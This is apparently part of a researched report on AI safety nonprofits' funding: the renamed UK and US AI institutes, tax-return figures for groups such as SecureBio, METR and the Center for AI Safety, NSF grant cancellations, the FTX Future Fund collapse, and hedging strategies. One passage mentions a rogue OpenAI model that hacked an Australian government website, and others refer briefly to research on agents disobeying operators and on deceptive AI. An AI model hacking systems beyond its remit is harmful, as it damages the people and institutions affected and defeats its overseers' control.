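### Did the new name cost anyone a grant?

No source reports that the institute or its department withdrew an award after the renaming. The 20 systemic projects went ahead, including those on misinformation, and the two newer schemes opened afterwards. In 2026, however, new rounds failed to launch, which affected the Alignment Project even though ministers had praised it.

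Bias is the subject most likely to have lost out. None of the Challenge Fund's four priority areas mentions it, and none of the 20 systemic projects has it in the title. A proposal on bias might still have qualified under societal resilience, but after Kyle's letter a sensible applicant would have chosen another subject. There is no record of the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

The language of the funding calls also changed with the name. The Alignment Project asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. Both were already ordinary AI safety questions in 2023. The change posed little risk to nonprofits that could describe their work in terms of security.

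### Why the two institutes fared so differently

The British institute is a directorate of a government department, so Kyle could rename it as easily as Lutnick renamed the American one. Their similar legal status therefore does not explain why the two institutes fared differently.

The sharpest difference between the American and British renamings was in the attitude of the politicians in charge. Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation in the name of national security, while Kyle told Parliament that risks from the models themselves were part of the job. The American renaming also followed a change of president, while one British party has governed since before the institute changed its name. But continuity of party cannot explain why Labour, when it took over, kept both the institute, which was founded under the Conservatives in 2023, and the Conservatives' grant scheme. Cross-party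 agreement is a better explanation, though it is not enough either, since members of both US parties have sponsored a bill to give the American office more money.

The multi-year settlement explains less of the difference between the British and American institutes than it seems to. It promised the British institute a steady sum to 2030, but that sum was slightly lower than before, and the American budget was also flat. By October 2026, neither office had grown since its renaming. The British one was much larger to begin with, with a budget of £66 million in the financial year that started six weeks after Kyle's speech.

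The incidents of 2026 probably explain the timing of the increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, mentioned the extra £120 million alongside a run of security failures, including a rogue OpenAI model that had hacked an Australian government website. Two days before the Treasury's announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. That was too late to have shaped the Budget much, but the earlier incidents could have influenced it. The industry body techUK had also asked for a bigger institute in its Budget submission (techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)).

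The United States had the same incidents, most of them involving its own companies, but the American office's appropriation did not rise. One reason is that a British chancellor's spending plans normally pass, while the American office's supporters must win over separate committees in Congress.

The two governments also have different interests in testing. Most of the leading models come from American companies, so a bad result does Britain little harm and gives it influence over firms it does not host. The British Treasury even argued that better security would give investors confidence to build in Britain. For the American government, a bad result embarrasses its own country's industry. This difference is probably the most important of the causes, and it would also explain the treatment of staff. The British institute advertises that it has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind,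 while Collin Burns lost his post at the American office for having worked at Anthropic.

British funding is still exposed to politics. Healey added £120 million in a single Budget, and a later chancellor could remove it the same way. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, several months before the current settlement ends, and no government hostile to the institute's work has yet controlled its budget.

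## How much do AI safety nonprofits depend on government money?

Most AI safety nonprofits that publish useful income figures seem to get little of their money directly from governments. SecureBio, which has the clearest record, received no government grants in 2023 or 2024, and government contracts could have supplied at most 4.5% of its 2024 income. US nonprofits in general are far more exposed, and about a third of those that provide services had some disruption to their government funding in the first half of 2025. AI safety nonprofits can still lose university partners, colleagues and access when a government changes policy, and their accounts would not show those losses.

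### What a US tax return reveals

Most US charities with revenue of $200,000 or more must file a full Form 990, a public annual return. Its front page, as in Partnership on AI's *2024 990 form* (2026), lists all contributions and grants on one line and revenue from the charity's services on another. Many online databases copy little more than that, so they don't separate federal grants from private donations.

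A later line on the form lists government grants separately, and Intellispect's *SecureBio Inc* reproduces it for 2023. If an agency instead buys a service under contract, the nonprofit normally reports the payment as programme revenue, together with fees from private customers. The return therefore gives a range for government income, from the government grants line alone to that line plus all programme revenue.

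SecureBio works on preventing pandemics, including those that someone might cause with the help of AI. Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, a summary of its tax returns, shows $0 in government grants in 2023 and 2024, and programme revenue that rose from $18,529 to $326,249. Even if all of that revenue came from government, it would be 0.4% of SecureBio's income in 2023 and 4.5% in 2024. Its other contributions could still include a federal subaward from a university, which would raise those shares.

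The figures for other organisations are patchier:

| Organisation | Period | Income | Government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 2023 | $4.3m | No grants; contracts at most 0.4% |
| SecureBio | 2024 | $7.3m | No grants; contracts at most 4.5% |
| METR | 2024 | $13.6m | No contracts; any grants are included with donations |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $22,100 | At most $22,100, under 1% of its spending |
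| Center for AI Safety | 2022–2024 | $33.0m | None identified, but one university grant has an unclear source |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | $15.4m in traced grants | None among the traced grants |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $45.4m | No separate line in its accounts |
| Epoch AI | Not given | Not given | Some contracts, including with a UK department |

METR tests advanced AI agents and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Contributions made up 99.7% of its 2024 revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. ProPublica also links to audits of nonprofits that spent at least $750,000 in federal grants in a year, but it shows none for METR. If METR spent less than that, federal grants paid for less than about 9% of its $8.2 million in spending.

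METR's 2024 return is already out of date. On its website, METR lists the UK AI Security Institute as a funder and says "a small part" of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. METR reported no programme revenue for 2024, so the European payments probably began later. It gives no amount for either source.

Redwood Research had revenue of $22,100 in 2024 but spent $2.92 million, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. It could do this because it had raised almost $26 million in 2021 and 2022, all from grants and contributions, as Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group* shows. For an organisation like this, the government's share of one year's income can be a very misleading measure of dependence on government money. If $11,050 of Redwood's 2024 revenue had come from a government, that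 share would have been half, but losing the money would have made almost no difference.

The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its revenue was $6.7 million in 2022, $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference that takes the figures from tax returns. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* traces about half of the 2023 and 2024 revenue, $13.0 million, to nine grantmakers, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures.

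Georgetown University gave the center $361,000. The listing does not show whether the money came from the federal government, a donor or the university itself. Even if all of it was federal, it was only 3.5% of the center's 2024 revenue.

Grantable relies on Form 990s, which federal agencies don't file, so its list of funders would omit a direct grant from NSF. The list is good evidence of private funding, but it doesn't rule out government funding.

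The same caution applies to FAR.AI, which researches how to make AI systems trustworthy. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists four grants in 2025, totaling $15.4 million. About 94% of that came from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages giving accounts for private donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money it was.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, received $45.2 million in contributions and $152,000 in interest in 2025. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* list no other income. The institute passed $26.7 million on to other charities, so some nonprofits without a government grant depend on its money.

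Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, earns some money by selling research to governments. Its *Support us* attributes most of its funding to grants and donations but also lists contracts with companies such as Google and with the UK technology department. A government customer can decide not to order another report, which is quicker than cancelling a grant and attracts less attention.

These organisations may come to depend somewhat more on governments. In February 2026 the UK institute announced 60 awards averaging about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. A grant of that size would cover 15% of a nonprofit's $4 million annual budget if it lasted one year, or 7.5% a year if it lasted two. Returns for 2024 don't include any of this money because the awards came later.

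### Do any of them refuse government money?

METR and FAR.AI publish limits on taking money from AI companies, but not on taking it from governments. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. METR says it stays independent so that it can choose the most promising research and keep its findings accurate.

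FAR.AI does some paid consulting for developers. In *We are committed to transparency*, it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total income. It sets no such cap for governments and offers them discounts, or free work if it has the capacity.

These policies make sense while companies build the models and governments mostly worry about them. But a government can also want an evaluation to reach a particular result. The renamed American office has a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology, so an evaluator that got half its income from that office would have some reason to go easy on American models. METR's reasons for refusing company money would also apply to money from that office.

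### How US nonprofits in general fared

Faulk, Kim and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran the best survey of the 2025 disruption, covering 2,737 US nonprofits from April to June. Faulk and Kim's *1 in 3 US nonprofits that serve communities lost government funding* reports that 21% had lost a grant or contract, 27% had experienced a delay or freeze, and 6% had received a stop-work order. Only a third reported any disruption, so many must have had more than one of these problems.

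The affected nonprofits got 42% of their revenue from governments on average. When surveyed a few months into the cuts, 29% of them had cut staff and 21% were serving fewer people. Many leaders expected layoffs by the end of the year.

The survey left out universities, hospitals and very small nonprofits, so it would have missed the newest AI safety groups. It covered state and local funding as well as federal, but federal cuts can also reach nonprofits through state and local budgets. On average, more than a third of state revenue comes from the federal government, according to The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown*.

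Nonprofits that receive government grants would usually run a deficit without them. In 2021 the typical recipient could have covered its costs without the grants in only two of the 435 US congressional districts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Government Was Once a Steady Partner for Nonprofits. That's Changing*. By 2023 it could not have done so in any district (Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026)). Based on the figures above, SecureBio would have had a surplus in both 2023 and 2024 even without its programme revenue.

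A later survey, *State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026), sampled organisations more like AI safety nonprofits, because all of them had support from at least one large foundation. It was sent to 887 leaders in February 2026 and got 380 replies. More than a third said their government funding had fallen since January 2025, and more than 40% said their foundation funding had fallen. About 30% had fewer staff. Nearly half felt pressure to change how they described their work in public. Such pressure could affect a nonprofit with "safety" in its name even if it has no government grant.

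### Exposure that does not appear in the accounts

A nonprofit with no government income still competes for donations with those that have lost government money. George Mason University's *Nonprofit Trends and Impacts Study* found that the cuts had made fundraising harder even for nonprofits without government funding. Foundations can't make up for the cuts, because government grants to nonprofits total at least $240 billion a year, more than double what all foundations give.

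Competition for grants is probably mild among donors who give specifically to AI safety, since charities such as food banks would not apply to them. It could be much stronger at foundations that also support causes far from AI. Two of these, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, support METR and presumably hear from many organisations that have lost federal money.

Government cuts can also affect AI safety nonprofits through their university partners. The Center for AI Safety gives academics free time on a cluster of 256 specialised chips, and in 2023 more than 200 researchers used it for 63 projects, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. In a user survey, 70% said their project would not have been possible at the same scale without it. But NSF often pays the doctoral students who run the experiments. If NSF cancels a student's grant, the center loses no income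 but has paid for computing that nobody uses. By August 2025, NSF had cancelled or suspended roughly 200 computing grants, by the estimate given earlier, so only a small minority of partners would have lost one.

A researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country. The University of California researchers got their grants back 73 days after the first cancellation letters, which would have been too late for an H-1B colleague laid off on the first day. A nonprofit working with that lab could permanently lose a co-author even though the grant was restored. Other nonprofits, if they had spare money and some experience sponsoring visas, could have hired good people in the summer of 2025.

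An award can also become harder to manage even if nobody cancels it. In 2025 federal agencies offered buyouts to career staff, including programme officers who managed nonprofits' grants (Giving Compass). A grantee whose officer left would have kept its money but might have had nobody to approve a change of plan or warn it about a new priority.

METR, which tests AI models, could most likely carry on testing if the US institute cut off contact, though it would lose some influence over federal guidance. Governments can help testing organisations get access to models, but METR has worked directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access. It belongs to the US institute's consortium, works with the British institute and advises the European one, so it is also unlikely to lose all its official contacts at once.

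A new evaluator without those relationships would be hurt more by losing government backing. Companies have little reason to give an unknown group access to an unreleased model, and a government institute's backing may be the best reference the group can get.

### Two budgets of $4 million

Suppose two nonprofits each spend $4 million a year: $3 million on 20 staff, at $150,000 apiece including benefits, and $1 million on computing, rent and other expenses. Each has $1 million in reserve, enough for three months. One gets 10% of its income from a three-year federal award, and the other gets 50%. The agency ends both awards after 18 months, and all other income stays the same.

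The first nonprofit is short by $33,333 a month and the second by $166,667. Reserves that would cover *R* months of full spending last *R* ÷ *s* months when a share *s* of income disappears:

- at 10%, 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 months
- at 50%, 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 months

The first nonprofit can therefore outlast the 18 months left on its award without cutting anyone. The second can't, and if it spends its whole reserve before cutting, it will have nothing left for severance pay. A careful director would act sooner. The last two rows of the table assume that each nonprofit takes three months to decide and give notice, then cuts enough posts to close the gap:

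| | 10% from the award | 50% from the award |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent balance lost | $600,000 | $3 million |
| Reserves used if nobody leaves | $600,000 over 18 months (1.8 months of spending) | All $1 million in 6 months |
| Reserves used if it cuts after 3 months | $100,000 (0.3 months of spending) | $500,000 (1.5 months of spending) |
| Posts lost if it cuts after 3 months | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

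The award paid for only half of the second nonprofit's budget, but the nonprofit loses 70% of its staff because its rent and computing costs stay the same in the example. If those costs shrank in proportion to the staff, it would lose ten posts and the first nonprofit would lose two. Either way, the second nonprofit would be among the worst cases. Of the 107 organisations in the 2026 survey that had cut staff, 5% had lost more than half, while 43% had lost a tenth or less.

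The size of the award also determines whether a nonprofit can realistically go to court. By September 2026, the associations that sued NSF had waited 15 months without relief. The first nonprofit could afford the $500,000 needed to keep all its staff for that long, but the second could not afford the $2.5 million it would need.

The assumption that other income stays the same may be too optimistic. Justice & Joy, a group in Portland, Oregon, that supports girls and young women, lost a $3 million federal agreement on 22 April 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026). The agreement was one of its biggest sources of income. The government told the group that its work no longer served agency priorities, in almost the same words that NSF's grant terms use. A private award it had been expecting also fell through, and it had to cut its payroll.

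Some real AI safety nonprofits hold more than three months' reserves. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, enough to cover almost eight months of spending at that year's rate, and Redwood had enough for more than two years. With as many months of reserves as METR, the second nonprofit in the example would have lasted almost 16 months instead of six. These are upper estimates, because donors may have given some of the money for particular projects.

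A nonprofit that relies heavily on federal grants would find it harder to build a reserve like that, because it cannot save money from an NSF grant. To save enough to cover three months of spending, the first nonprofit would have to set aside 28% of one year's non-federal income, and the second would need half.

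## Is government money riskier than private donations, and what reduces the risk?

In 2025 an average $1 million NSF award had an expected loss of roughly $19,000 to $29,000, compared with almost nothing in earlier years. Private money can fail more completely. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its grant fund stopped paying within days, and some grantees had to give money back. A nonprofit that draws on both sources is safer than one that relies on only one, provided it could survive losing the government's share.

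### How likely was an NSF award to end early?

NSF had 58,081 active awards in fiscal year 2024, close to its average for the previous five years. The 1,752 grants on its May 2025 list of cancelled grants were 3.0% of that number. The Guardian (2025), using Grant Witness data, reported nearly 2,000 cancelled grants, of which 420 had been reinstated. That is about 3.4% of active awards before reinstatements and 2.7% after.

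If cancellations had hit 3% of projects at random, the chance that they would have missed all 11 projects in NSF's AI safety programme is about 70%. An earlier estimate based on a rougher count of awards was 60%.

The expected loss on an award is the chance of cancellation multiplied by the money still unpaid. Cancelled grants had on average about 69% of their value left, so a $1 million award would have had $690,000 at stake. There are two ways to estimate the chance:

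- By number of awards: 2.7% × $690,000 = about $19,000.
- By money: the $762 million still lost in June 2026 was 4.2% of the $17.9 billion that Congress had given NSF and NSF had not yet spent. 4.2% × $690,000 = about $29,000.

The second figure is higher because the cancelled grants were larger than average. It may still be too low, since the $17.9 billion includes money for buildings and NSF's own running costs. The choice of how to measure lost money affects the estimate less. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) put the loss at $693 million, before the database began recording each grant's balance as of its first disruption. Using that total would give about $27,000.

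Most grantees lose nothing and a few lose most of the award, so no grantee actually loses $19,000. AIP described one cancelled grant, for a semiconductor internship programme at Portland State University. NSF ended the three-year grant of almost $1 million after one year, so the programme lost about two-thirds of the money if it had spent evenly. One of the professors thought the programme's name, Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers, was probably to blame.

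Grant terminations appear to have been much rarer before 2025. Louie (2025), who worked on an NSF project that lost its funding on 18 April, swore in a court declaration that, to Louie's knowledge, earlier terminations had been reserved for scientific or budgetary misconduct. NSF has no convenient public data to check this against. NIH ended fewer than six grants midstream between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). By April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 NIH awards with $539 million unspent.

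About 55,300 NIH awards were active when Trump returned to office, so NIH's cancellation rate was about 2.5%, close to NSF's. If NIH had a similar number of active awards in earlier years, its cancellation rate then was below one in 100,000 a year, and the expected loss on the same $690,000 was under $6.

### Why 2025 is a weak guide

The risk to a new award depends almost entirely on how often years like 2025 occur. If they happen once a decade, the expected loss is about $2,000 to $3,000 a year. If every year of a three-year, $1 million award were like 2025, the expected loss would be roughly $40,000 to $60,000 over the three years. The data include only one such year, which is too few to estimate the frequency reliably.

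A drop in new awards was also a risk. Terminations nearly stopped in 2026, but new awards, which had already begun to fall, became much scarcer. The Association of American Universities (AAU) cites Grant Witness figures showing that NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985, compared with an average of 11,380 a year over the previous four years.

For a nonprofit seeking a new $1 million award, the fall in awards mattered more than the cancellations. If the number of proposals stayed the same, the 24% fall in 2025 cut the average value of an application by about $65,000, at least twice the expected loss from cancellation. Awards fell more steeply in 2026.

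### Subject and host institution

An NSF award's subject changed its risk by a factor of about ten. STEM education gets 13% of NSF's budget but accounted for 65% of the money on the May 2025 list. NSF's research account, which pays for computing and the other research directorates, gets 79% and accounted for the remaining 35%. If unspent balances follow the same pattern, the expected losses come out like this:

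| $1 million award with $690,000 unspent, 2025 | Chance of loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average, by number of awards | 2.7% | $19,000 |
| Average, by money | 4.2% | $29,000 |
| Research directorates, including computing | 1.9% | $13,000 |
| STEM education | 21% | $147,000 |
| Any subject at Harvard | Close to 100% | Up to $690,000, before any recovery |

A technical AI safety award would most likely fall in the third row. A project on AI literacy could fall in the fourth.

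Using a disfavoured word put a grant at risk, but most NSF grants that used one were not cancelled. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 38% of new NSF awards in 2023 and 2024 contained at least one term from a screening list that NIH later used. If that share held for all active awards, about 22,000 contained one. Even if every grant on the May list was among them, NSF cancelled fewer than 8% of those 22,000.

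The last row of the table has nothing to do with a grant's subject. Nearly 200 of the cancelled grants belonged to Harvard and were part of a general termination of the university's grants, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Including the 280 suspensions at UCLA and the 18 at Berkeley, NSF stopped almost 500 awards, a little under 1% of its portfolio, because of where the researchers worked. That is a small risk for an award picked at random, but the government tends to target universities with many grants, and these are the natural partners for a safety nonprofit.

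The Harvard block also casts doubt on estimates of how many cancelled grants were about diversity. Tarar and colleagues flagged 185 of the 257 terminations in Massachusetts as diversity-related. If the 257 include Harvard's grants, well over 100 of Harvard's grants must have been flagged, although NSF ended them because of the university. This may be because many applicants mention wider participation when they describe a project's broader impacts.

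### How private money fails

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By the end of June it had made about $132 million in grants and investments. On 2 November a news site reported on the weak finances of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had already promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

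Grantees could also lose money they had already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover certain payments the company made before bankruptcy, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. FTX's estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million the center had received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities linked to the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would give back its $1.25 million.

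NSF grantees lost their unspent balances, but NSF did not demand the return of money they had properly spent.

Large donors can also choose to leave a field. The MacArthur Foundation, then one of the biggest private funders of work on nuclear weapons policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave, and made its last grants in the field about two years later. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had funded on its behalf, including research on whether digital minds could have moral status. AI safety as a whole kept its support, but nonprofits in the abandoned areas lost their most likely donor, even if their work was excellent.

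| | NSF cancellations, 2025 | FTX Future Fund, 2022 | A large donor's planned exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually none | About nine days | Often a year or more |
| Who decides | Officials, some of them using lists from outside the agency | Nobody at the fund | The donor |
| Legal claim | A suit for money, or a constitutional claim if there is evidence | At best, a place among the creditors | Only for grants already signed |
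| Money already spent | Safe if properly spent | The estate may reclaim it | Safe |
| Who loses at once | Grantees in disfavoured subjects or at disfavoured universities | Every grantee | Every grantee in that area, as grants end |

NSF gave grantees less warning than a donor who plans an exit would. Six associations that sued the agency alleged that grantees had received "no advance notice, and indeed no process whatsoever" (Democracy Forward, 2025). Government grantees have better legal claims than most private ones, but for a small nonprofit, suing is slow and may not bring the grant back.

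With both government and private money, grantees also tend to lose funding in groups. *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations* reports that in spring 2025 NIH ended every award in its FIRST programme, which helped universities recruit faculty, regardless of what the recruits were studying. According to Democracy Forward's complaint, NSF at one point allowed some new awards but told staff to hold all grants to colleges and universities. A nonprofit applying in its own name might have escaped that order, but one relying on a university's subaward would not have.

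Private and NSF funding may carry similar risks in bad times, though NSF's risk was far smaller before 2025. If AI safety had five large donors over ten years and one collapsed, the rate of private failure would be 2% a year. A collapse like FTX's can cost a grantee the spent part of an award as well as the unspent part, so the expected loss on $1 million would be up to $20,000, about the same as at NSF in 2025. This estimate is rough because it rests on one event and an assumed number of donors.

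### The case for taking government money, and the case against

The strongest argument for government money is that it can stop a single decision from closing an organisation. Suppose a nonprofit gets all its income from one donor, who has a 2% chance of failing each year. If it replaces half of that income with a government award that has a 3% chance of being cancelled each year, and the two risks are independent, its chance of losing at least some income in a year rises from 2% to about 5%. But its chance of losing everything falls from 2% to 0.06%. Most directors would accept that trade, because a nonprofit can recover from losing half its income and usually can't recover from losing all of it.

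Supporters of public science funding add that governments have long been dependable. Grant Witness (2026) wrote that before 2025 "scientists have been able to count on timely, predictable processes". Tabbye Chavous, executive director of the American Educational Research Association, called federal support "essential to advancing knowledge" (AERA, 2026). Both were protesting NSF's conduct, so they were defending a system they thought the administration was breaking.

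Government funding can also help make up for private donors' blind spots. A few people at a few foundations decide what most AI safety researchers work on, and if they share a blind spot, the whole field has it. NSF's outside reviewers come from universities across the country and have no stake in a particular donor's opinions, so a researcher can apply there with an idea the field's main donor dislikes.

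But government money can create a new dependence that is harder to see in the accounts. The clearest evidence comes from economics. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studied how economists reacted after news outlets published lists of words that US agencies were flagging in early 2025. Economists at universities that rely heavily on federal research money used those words less in work on gender, race and the environment, including in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The paper concludes that "self-censorship may explain this reduction better than direct grant cancellation". If so, government funding for a university can influence researchers there who receive none of it.

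The independence assumption in the calculation above can fail too. An administration that dislikes AI safety could both cancel awards and frighten private donors. A private donor may also stop giving because it thinks government money has made its support unnecessary, which would leave the nonprofit with an elected government as its only funder.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a nonprofit stands to lose. A second funder almost always reduces the risk of losing income, but it protects the freedom to say unwelcome things only while the nonprofit could manage without that funder's money. Government money is fairly safe on both counts when it makes up 10% of a budget. At 50%, even a confident director would probably hesitate to publish a report that embarrassed the agency.

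### Bridge funds

When NSF began cancelling grants in 2025, several private foundations and universities offered bridge funding, which keeps a project going until it finds another source of money. The Spencer Foundation and three other foundations offered up to $25,000 to education researchers whose NSF grants had ended. Harvard set aside $250 million of its own money for research that the government had stopped funding.

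The average cancelled NSF grant had about $550,000 left, so $25,000 replaced less than 5% of it. That amount would pay one researcher for two months, at $150,000 a year including benefits. It could be enough to finish an analysis or store data properly, but not to keep a team together. The Portland State professors had to look for replacement money in the same month as a planned symposium to celebrate their programme.

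AI safety has used bridge money before. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding. It could do this quickly because it was already the field's largest donor, but for the same reason, this kind of rescue doesn't reduce the field's dependence on it.

A fund set up in advance would need surprisingly little money if it only bought time. Suppose 50 nonprofits each hold a $1 million, three-year award:

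- Each spends about $28,000 a month.
- Three months of cover costs about $83,000 per award.
- If the government cancelled all 50 at once, the fund would pay out about $4.2 million.

Replacing the unspent balances would cost up to $34.5 million. In an ordinary insurance pool, members without losses pay for those with them. That works badly here because many members could lose funding at the same time, so it would be wiser to make the fund large enough for the worst case and to promise only a few months of funding.

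### Spreading awards, staff and costs

Awards from more than one country protect a nonprofit better than several awards from one government, because political changes that look alike can affect grantees very differently, as they did after the two institutes changed their names.

This protection has drawbacks. The UK institute's Challenge Fund pays in arrears, exchange rates move, and each government has its own reporting rules. The protection also doesn't cover a shortage of new calls for proposals. The UK institute shelved a second round of its Alignment Project in the same year that NSF's awards slowed.

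Splitting each core employee's salary across several awards costs less. Suppose a nonprofit has three researchers, each paid $150,000 a year, and three awards of $150,000 a year. If each award pays for one researcher, a cancellation removes that person's whole salary, and the nonprofit must lay them off or find $12,500 a month. If each researcher works a third of the time on each award, a cancellation leaves the same monthly gap, but no one loses all their funding, and the team keeps all its skills while the director looks for more money.

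Staff whose salaries are split across grants have to actually work on each one, because federal rules require salary charges to reflect the work people do. A nonprofit can't move someone to another grant only on paper when one ends. Splitting staff time also means more meetings and timesheets, and researchers have to switch between several projects. Directors usually do best to use unrestricted donations to pay the people they can't replace, such as the head of research or the engineer who runs the computing cluster.

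Some grantees, including University of California labs, have protected themselves by hiring less (Newsday, 2026). A lab that delays hiring someone for six months loses half a year of that person's work, even if the government never cancels another grant.

A grantee can also try to limit what it owes on the day an award ends, though NSF's terms leave little room for this. NSF's *Award Administration Disputes and Misconduct* caps the agency's payments on a terminated award at the award amount or, if the grantee promised to share costs, at NSF's share, whichever is less. Suppose a nonprofit promised to pay 20% of a project and has spent $500,000 by the termination date. On a strict reading, NSF would pay no more than $400,000, even if the nonprofit had planned to contribute its part in the final year. A small organisation should therefore avoid promising to share costs, or should pay its part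 early.

Nonprofits have more room to negotiate with universities, private donors and suppliers. A nonprofit with a subaward can ask the university for 60 days' notice and for the cost of commitments it can't cancel, such as rent. At $25,000 a month, two months' notice would be worth $50,000. The university may refuse, because NSF might not reimburse it. Suppliers are often easier to negotiate with, and a cloud computing contract that the nonprofit can end with a month's notice limits its losses if any funder cancels.

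### Describing the work as security

The easiest protection is for a nonprofit to change how it describes its work. Both governments now describe their institutes' work in terms of security, so a nonprofit can fairly accurately present research on controlling AI agents as security research. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has won or saved an AI safety grant. But two 2026 studies of American researchers in other fields suggest that changing the wording can help keep funding while harming the research somewhat.

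In March 2025, NIH told its staff to review awards before releasing funds. If an award did not support diversity activities but contained language about them, staff were to ask for a new version without that language. Xie and colleagues compared the summaries of continuing NIH awards in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Of 5,461 summaries that contained a term from the screening list, 40% contained none a year later. In the previous year, only four of 5,242 summaries lost all their terms.

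The changes were more common when the money was late. Among awards that NIH renewed on time, 28% of the flagged summaries lost every term, compared with 55% for awards renewed more than 90 days late. The study can't show who made each edit, or whether the delay put pressure on researchers or gave officials more time to ask for changes.

The projects kept their funding, so in that sense the new wording worked. But NIH's software uses the summaries to calculate how much the agency spends on each subject. Among projects that NIH had counted as minority health research, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. At least part of the fall in minority health research in NIH's records is therefore due to the changed wording.

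Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a population, and judged that 49 had also changed their stated aims concerning that population. The summaries don't show whether the researchers changed their laboratory or clinical work.

Rohner and colleagues come closer to measuring a change in the research itself. They analysed about 28,000 economics working papers, which show the effects of a policy quickly because economists publish them before journal review. After early 2025, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at universities with high federal funding than at other American universities. About half of that drop came from papers whose main question was about those subjects, and the rest could be mostly a change in vocabulary.

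Classifying economists by their own university instead of by their whole team makes the estimated effect about half as large and no longer statistically significant. There was also no clear sign that the more exposed universities produced fewer papers, so the economists seem to have kept working, with some moving to safer questions.

In 2003 members of Congress questioned NIH grants for research on sexuality and HIV. NIH withdrew none of them, but about half of the researchers surveyed afterwards had removed words from their applications, and 17% had dropped studies, according to earlier work that Xie and colleagues cite. In 2026 AERA asked researchers, including some who had not lost a grant, whether they had changed their plans. The survey closed on 29 June, and AERA was still reviewing the answers in July.

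For AI safety, the main danger in using the language of security is that some subjects don't fit it. Research on whether an AI agent will disobey its operator fits easily, but research on whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients, or on whether companies should slow down, fits poorly. If every applicant chooses a project that sounds like security, the last two questions will lose researchers even if officials never reject a proposal.

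Private donors could also misjudge what work is already being done. A foundation that searches grant records for work on deceptive AI might find very little because the researchers described it as cybersecurity. It might then pay for work that already exists and miss a gap elsewhere. A nonprofit can reduce this problem by giving its donors an accurate description of each project alongside the wording it used for the government.

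Rewording a proposal also fails when officials object to the work itself. Xie and colleagues found that the termination rate for NIH awards naming sexual and gender minorities was 38 percentage points higher than for other awards, even after adjusting for how many listed words each summary contained. A team whose research supports stricter rules for AI companies could get past a keyword search by calling it security research, but an official who opposed those rules could still object after reading the proposal.
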